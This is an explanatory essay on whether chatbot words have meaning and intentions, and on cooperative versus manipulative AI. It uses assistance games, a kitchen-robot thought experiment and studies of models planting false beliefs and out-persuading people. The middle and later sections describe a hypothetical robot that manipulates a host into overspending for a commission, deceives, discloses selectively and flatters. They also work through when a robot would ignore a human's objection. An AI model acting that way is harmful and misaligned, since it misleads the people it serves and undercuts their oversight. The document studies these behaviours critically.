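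Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a chatbot's words have no meaning. In their main example, Sita sees something in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would say that Sita's statement is false, which suggests that her intention determines what "bat" means here. On their view, a chatbot has no such intention when it produces the word "bat", so there is no fact about which kind of bat the word refers to. Readers supply an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text, as they might if an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell a sentence.

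Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, agree that chatbots seem to lack communicative intentions but deny that words need them to have meaning. Suppose a doctor points at Room 9 and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." The doctor doesn't know that the patients have swapped rooms or that the doctor's own watch has stopped. The nurse treats the wrong patient at the wrong time and can fairly claim to have followed instructions. The sentence had a meaning that the doctor didn't intend. Similarly, someone who mistakenly says "bat" instead of "racket" has still said "bat".

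Stone and Stojnić also point out that critics of chatbots rely on the chatbots' words having meaning. If a chatbot invents a quotation and attributes it to a writer, we can call the attribution false only because the sentence has meaning. They seem to be right, since "The forks are in the dishwasher" can be true or false when a robot says it, whatever the robot does or doesn't intend.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account of how models work also has a weak point, their argument that a model encodes "bat" identically whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true only at the first step. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that each layer of the network then updates a word's encoding using the words before it, so "bat" after "cave" can end up encoded differently from "bat" after "cricket".

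Another of their arguments is harder to answer. If a community's language had the same sentences as English, in the same patterns, but with completely different meanings, a model trained only on its texts would turn out exactly like one trained on English. So nothing inside the model would determine which of the two languages it was using.

### The octopus on the telegraph line

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply to A. Eventually it gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

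The octopus handles small talk well. But when A describes a new catapult for coconuts and asks B to build one, the octopus can only reply with something like "Great idea!" because it doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and urgently asks what to do, and the octopus can't help. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on linguistic form can't learn meaning, which they define as a link between form and what speakers intend to communicate.

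As a prediction about what such systems would be able to do, this has failed. Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, which gave silly answers, but current language models give sensible advice about bears and catapults. They have of course read far more than the messages of two islanders, including what other people have written about bears. The claim about meaning could still be true, and there are several replies to it:

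- Meaning isn't only reference. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that much of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to others, which text can teach. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a pattern alone is never about anything. A circuit that lights a lamp only when two switches are on follows the same pattern as the word "and", but it isn't saying anything.
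- Text preserves some of the structure of the world. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points to work in which researchers mapped a language model's encodings of words onto a vision model's encodings of images and retrieved the right visual concepts. So the octopus could know that coconuts resemble melons more than ropes. It still couldn't pick one out on a beach unless somebody supplied the mapping.
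- A community can fix what a word refers to. Somebody whose only belief about the mathematician Peano is false can still talk about Peano, because they got the name from people who did. Mandelkern and Linzen think that a model can borrow reference from its training text in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing takes an intention to use the name as others do. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor.
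- The octopus already has intentions. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) objects that a creature that joins a conversation because it is lonely must already have some concept of communication and want to take part in it. This is a fair criticism of the story. But without the loneliness, the octopus would be more like a language model and would know no more about coconuts.

*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) gives the simplest reply for a household robot, which is that most leading systems now process images and sound as well as text, so objections to text-only systems don't apply to them. Unlike the octopus, a robot that has seen, held and washed forks has learned from more than text. It could still lack communicative intentions, because it could see a fork without wanting to tell anyone about it.

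### Intentions as good predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers a way to decide whether a machine has intentions without examining its internal workings. If treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour well, then on his view the system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, 2025). Dennett calls this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance.

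Not everything qualifies, as Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* Gravity explains an apple's fall at least as simply as a desire to reach the ground would, and it better predicts what would happen in other circumstances. But explaining why a person bought a coffee by describing their cells would be vastly more complicated than saying that they wanted one.

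Lederman and Mahowald apply this test to a name invented by a language model. When they asked for a story with a new name for a historical figure, the model called Robespierre "Marion Starlight". A model's text might get its meaning from the training data, as a photocopy gets its meaning from the original book, but the model could hardly have copied what this name means. The simplest explanation is that the model intends the name to stand for Robespierre, which also predicts how it would answer further questions about the character. Lederman and Mahowald take this as evidence of intentions for anyone who gives Dennett's view some credence. They don't think it shows great intelligence, since rabbits and spiders have intentions too.

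Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act, since beliefs and desires require both. They find strong evidence that the models represent the world. In one study, researchers trained a model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and a second program could then read the state of each square from the model's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence for stable dispositions suggestive but inconclusive.

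Stone and Stojnić are more sceptical. They argue that nothing guarantees that the preference scores used to train a chatbot consistently favour conveying one particular proposition. They add that intentions involve commitment, and it is unclear whether a chatbot commits to anything. But the training target doesn't settle what a system does, just as evolution selected people for leaving descendants and they still want other things. Agents that work on one task for hours and try another route when the first fails also behave more as if they were committed to a goal than a chatbot answering a single question does. That makes it easier to credit them with intentions, though not necessarily with the intention to be understood.

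### Can a chatbot assert something?

To assert something is to put it forward as true, and some philosophers think this takes more than intentions. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements. First, the system's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, which training for correctness may give them. Second, other agents must be able to sanction the system for what it says. Williams and Bayne explain that this means losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough people press its complaints button. It responds to criticism but has nothing to lose, so it asserts nothing, and they see little reason to think that chatbots are different.

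*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) suggests that users are playing a game of make-believe. On this view, a chatbot's words are literally meaningless but have a meaning within the game, and we can learn from them much as we learn from scientific instruments. Williams and Bayne object that this makes a chatbot no more of a speaker than a calculator, and propose an intermediate category, proto-assertion. A toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "zoo!" has some grasp of what the word means and of what the listener needs to know, and chatbots may likewise meet each condition for assertion in part. This is more plausible than a sharp boundary, but it leaves open how fully a system must meet each condition, and whether a thermometer might also qualify.

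### An announcement and a correction

A station loudspeaker plays the recording "The 7.40 to Leeds will not run today." It has no model of the passengers and would play the same message to an empty platform, but the message is useful to anyone waiting for that train. It is also real communication, because the railway staff who chose to play it intend passengers to learn about the train by recognising that the railway is telling them. The loudspeaker itself needs no intentions, and attributing beliefs to it would not help us predict anything we couldn't predict from a schedule of its recordings.

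Unlike with the loudspeaker, usually nobody has chosen the chatbot's sentences. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that we therefore can't settle who is responsible for a chatbot's words by treating it as speaking on somebody's behalf. Either it doesn't really speak, or we need a broader notion of responsibility.

Suppose the kitchen robot says "The forks are in the washer", and the person sets off towards the washing machine. The robot calls out, "The dishwasher!" This correction is useful whether it comes from a rule to use a longer word whenever somebody walks the wrong way or from a model of what the person thought "washer" meant. One correction can't show which, but a series of them might. If the person had misheard because the tap was running, for example, the robot should repeat itself more loudly instead of choosing a more precise word. A robot whose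 corrections fit the cause of each misunderstanding probably has some model of the listener.

Testing whether the robot also intends to be understood requires a more unusual case. Suppose a child has put some forks in the washing machine, and the person finds them there. A robot that only wanted forks on the table would be satisfied. One that also wanted to be understood would still have a reason to say that it had meant the dishwasher. If it behaved like this across many different situations, then on Dennett's view it would count as having a communicative intention.

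Hattiangadi and Schoubye would look inside the robot instead. But they describe a speaker's intention as a link in which a thought explains what the speaker says, and the speaker needn't be able to put the intention into words. A robot that stored "she thinks I meant the washing machine", and corrected itself because of that entry, would come fairly close to meeting this description if the entry was really about her and the washing machine.

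A guest can use what the robot says without settling these questions, but should know what kind of trust is appropriate. If the host says the sauce contains no nuts, the guest can trust this partly because the host doesn't want to be wrong, but if the robot says it, the guest should ask how it checked.

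## Does understanding a person make a machine cooperative?

Guests also trust what a host says about the nuts because the host is on their side. A robot that can work out what a guest believes and wants isn't necessarily on the guest's side. It could use that knowledge to help the guest or to talk the guest into something.

Great apes may understand others without cooperating with them. Tomasello and Carpenter (2007), in *Shared intentionality*, describe an experiment in which apes have to find hidden food. When a helpful person points to the right bucket, the apes look at it but don't conclude that the food is there. They do draw that conclusion when a person who has been competing with them strains to reach the bucket. One explanation is that the apes understand that a person wants the food, but not that a person wants to tell them where it is. Human infants understand this kind of pointing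 at 14 months.

Tomasello calls what the infants have shared intentionality, which means taking part in activities where people share goals, plans or attention and know together that they do. *Understanding and sharing intentions* (2005) argues that this takes a motivation to share mental states as well as skill in reading them. In another experiment, an adult stopped partway through a joint task. Children of 18 and 24 months tried to get the adult to rejoin, while three chimpanzees never tried this and mostly attempted to finish alone.

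Three chimpanzees are a small sample, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that other researchers think great apes may also form joint goals and commitments. Even if those researchers are right, reading intentions is still different from sharing them.

### What cooperation adds

Bratman (1999), in *Shared Cooperative Activity*, points out that two people can paint a house together without cooperating, for instance if neither cares what the other is doing. Cooperation in Bratman's sense has three features:

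- mutual responsiveness: each partner tries to respond to the other's intentions and actions, knowing that the other is doing the same;
- commitment to the joint activity: each intends that they do it together;
- commitment to mutual support: each is prepared to help the other with their part, at least in some circumstances.

The partners' detailed plans also have to fit together. If one intends to paint the house green all over and the other purple, they don't yet share an intention to paint it. Partners can have different reasons for taking part, as when rival parties pass a law together. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* adds that an overly manipulative motive may mean the activity is no longer shared.

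Suppose the kitchen robot's manufacturer earns a commission on wine and has programmed the robot to sell as much as possible. While the host and the robot plan a dinner, the host hesitates over a price and mentions that one guest knows a lot about wine. The robot correctly infers that the host is afraid of looking stingy. It remarks that this guest would notice a cheap wine, and the host buys a bottle they can't afford.

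The robot has responded closely to the host's state of mind, and their plans fit together. But the host has responded to a helpful intention that the robot doesn't have. The robot also has no commitment to support the host and treats the host's budget only as an obstacle. Kopp and Krämer cite a definition of cooperative dialogue in which partners consider each other's mental states, follow a joint goal, help each other reach it and trust each other to do so. The wine robot clearly meets only the first condition, and reading the host better would make the robot more harmful.

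### Assistance games

One way to make a machine cooperative is to give it no goal except the person's. An assistance game is a formal model of this idea, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. It has two players, a person and a machine, and both receive the same reward:

R(s, a_H, a_M; θ).

Here s is the state of the world, a_H and a_M are the actions of the person and the machine, and θ is what the person wants. The person knows θ. The machine knows how the reward depends on θ but starts with only a probability for each possible value of θ. Both players try to maximise the total reward over the whole game, so the machine does not also try to earn a commission that benefits only the manufacturer. The tasks that CLIPS solved were games of this kind.

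Mirsky and colleagues stress that teaching and communication become part of the problem both players have to solve. A person who wants six places laid might lay one completely before starting on the others. This is a slow way to lay a table alone, but it shows the robot how to lay the other five.

Uncertainty about θ also gives the machine a reason to let the person stop it. Late in the evening, the robot estimates a 70 per cent chance that the host wants the table cleared. Clearing it would gain 4 points if the host does, but lose 6 if the guests were still eating. The robot could instead reach slowly for the first plate and stop if the host objects.

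| What the robot does | Host wants the table cleared (70%) | Guests are still eating (30%) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clears the table at once | 4 | −6 | 1.0 |
| Leaves it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reaches slowly and stops if the host objects | 4 | 0 | 2.8 |

Giving the host a chance to object is worth 1.8 points more than clearing at once, so the robot should wait unless the delay loses more points than that. The same calculation applies to asking "Shall I clear?" But if the robot were certain, even wrongly, that the host wanted the table cleared, it would expect to gain nothing by waiting.

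The result also depends on how reliable the robot thinks the host is. A host who is deep in conversation may wave the robot away by mistake or fail to notice it. If the robot expects the host to give the wrong signal more than 39 per cent of the time, it should ignore the host and clear the table. For a robot that is 95 per cent sure, the threshold is about 7 per cent. Ignoring the host makes sense if the robot's estimates are right, but an overconfident robot will disregard an objection that could have corrected it.

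### Wrong models and moving goals

An assistance game requires a list of things the person might want and a model of how they show it, and either may be wrong. Mirsky and colleagues note that a correction can concern a single action, a mistaken guess about the goal, a general preference or the limits of the help somebody wants. Suppose the host takes a plate out of the robot's hand. The guest may not have finished, or the plate may be an heirloom that the host doesn't want a robot to touch. If the robot's list of possible goals covers only whether the course is over, it will conclude that the guests are still eating and try to take the heirloom again later. Mirsky and colleagues therefore want agents to recognise when they cannot represent what a person is trying to teach them.

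The basic game also has only one person. With two, somebody has to choose how much weight each person's wishes get. If clearing the table is worth 4 points to one host and −6 to the other, and their wishes count equally, the total is −2 and the robot should leave the table alone. If the first host's wishes count double, the total is +2 and the robot should clear it.

Finally, θ is fixed in the basic game, but people change their minds. A robot that assumes they don't may dismiss a new wish as a mistake. But if θ can change, the robot might earn a high reward by changing what the host wants. For example, it could persuade the host to prefer paper plates, which are easier to clear.

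### Persuasion, deception, omission and flattery

Influence isn't always objectionable, and its forms go wrong in different ways. The wine robot could sell its bottle by any of these:

- Persuasion: it argues that the red suits the lamb. This can be honest, and the host can weigh the argument.
- Deception: it says that the cheaper white is sold out, although it isn't, so that the host will believe something false.
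- Selective disclosure: it reads out the red's good reviews and leaves out the bad ones.
- Agreeing in order to please, which AI researchers call sycophancy: the host says "The red's perfect, isn't it?" and the robot agrees, although it has good evidence that the red is too sweet.

Selective disclosure can mislead even when every statement is true. Suppose the host thinks the red is as likely to be good as bad. Good wines get favourable reviews 80 per cent of the time and bad ones 40 per cent. After the robot reads out three favourable reviews, the host's probability that the wine is good rises to 89 per cent. If the robot had also read out the two unfavourable reviews, that probability would have been 47 per cent. But leaving things out can also be considerate, as when the robot doesn't mention a surprise party.

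Sycophancy requires the least understanding of a person, since the person has just said what they want to hear. Mirsky and colleagues warn that it reinforces agreement in place of useful correction. Deception may require a good model of what the other person can see and already knows.

### Planting a belief without saying anything

In June 2026, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues tested whether language models can use a model of a person's mind to plan (*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*). In the usual Sally-Anne test, the subject predicts where Sally will look for her marble. In their version, the language model had to give Sally a false belief about where the marble was. It might bring her into the room to see the marble, send her out and then move it.

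Models could move characters and objects between rooms, put objects in containers or take them out, and change an object's state, such as the temperature of a hotel minibar. The characters did as the model directed. Each goal combined up to three target beliefs, some true, some false and some about another character's beliefs. Each of the 120 goals was used in five settings, such as a hospital and a wedding, for a total of 600 tasks. Forty people recruited online each did 15 tasks in a click-and-drag version.

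For comparison, the models also read stories in which the goals had already been achieved and answered questions about who believed what. The results for the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs were:

| Model | Brought about the beliefs | Answered every question correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 84% |

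Two older, smaller Claude models almost never succeeded. People did better than every model except GPT-5, although their lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not statistically significant. People were also more consistent across the settings. Three of the models in the table were much better at reporting beliefs than at producing them, but GPT-5 was about equally good at both. These models date from 2025, so the gap may well have closed for other models too.

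People and models did better when all the target beliefs were true. Slater and colleagues consider this a good sign for alignment, but it seems a weak one. A model can give somebody a true belief just by letting them see the facts, whereas giving them a false one usually requires hiding something. The difference in performance was also much smaller for GPT-5. Because the models were following instructions, the test measures their ability to deceive or inform, not their willingness. It also leaves out most of what makes deception hard in real life, such as a host who refuses to leave the kitchen or wonders why the robot wants them to.

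### Persuasion in experiments and in everyday use

There is more evidence on open persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy, chatted with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. They weren't told which they were chatting with.

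The AI systems beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 percentage points, although the debaters had helped choose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. When 43 of them returned after coaching based on the AI that had beaten them, they still lost by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

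Volume seems to explain most of the AI systems' advantage. They averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and people were poor at telling when a partner was making things up.

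So these results don't show that AI persuades by understanding its listeners unusually well. Research on tailoring messages to individuals is also divided. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalisation had only small effects. Understanding the listener may matter more for selling wine to the host who fears looking stingy than for changing opinions on a policy, but these studies don't test that.

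The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points among the people who answered again. After about four and a half months, Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect an effect on donations.

Everyday use offers fewer chances to persuade. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they divided the users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation with it.

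On a yes-or-no version of the question, the covert arguments moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, which could be chance, while the open conversation moved it by 21. One reason for the gap is that 40 per cent of the covert group never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to the app. That can't explain the whole gap, though. On a finer scale, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations. Even if all of it came from the 60 per cent who encountered the topic, the effect on them would be about 0.06, far below the 0.36 for the open conversation.

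The comparison probably exaggerates the lasting difference, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately after it ended. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with paid conversations are likely to overstate the risk to democracies. That seems right for a political topic that people rarely raise with a chatbot, but it is less reassuring about a shopping assistant, because its users bring up the products themselves.

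### Reliance that matches competence

Mirsky and colleagues say that designers should aim for appropriate reliance, not maximum acceptance. People should rely on a machine as much as its demonstrated performance on the task justifies. Its manner is a poor guide, because a language model can sound confident, warm or empathetic whether or not it is competent. An explanation can also mislead people if it makes them more willing to delegate without giving them evidence that they should.

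Suppose the robot answers 100 questions about ingredients and gets 80 right. It reads the label for 60 of them and gets 59 right. It guesses the other 40 from the look of the dish and gets 21 right. If it sounds equally sure every time, the host can believe every answer and be wrong 20 times, or check all 100. If the robot says whether it read the label or guessed, the host can check only the 40 guesses and will be wrong once, though even one mistake in 60 may be too many for a guest with a nut allergy.

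User ratings alone measure this poorly, because a host who never discovers the mistakes may prefer the robot that always sounds sure. Mirsky and colleagues would instead measure whether people delegate, check and step in when they should.

They also cite models of trust that separate a partner's competence from its willingness to cooperate. The robot's record with labels is evidence of competence, but it can't show whether the robot recommends a wine for the host's benefit. To find out, someone would have to compare its recommendations with and without a commission.
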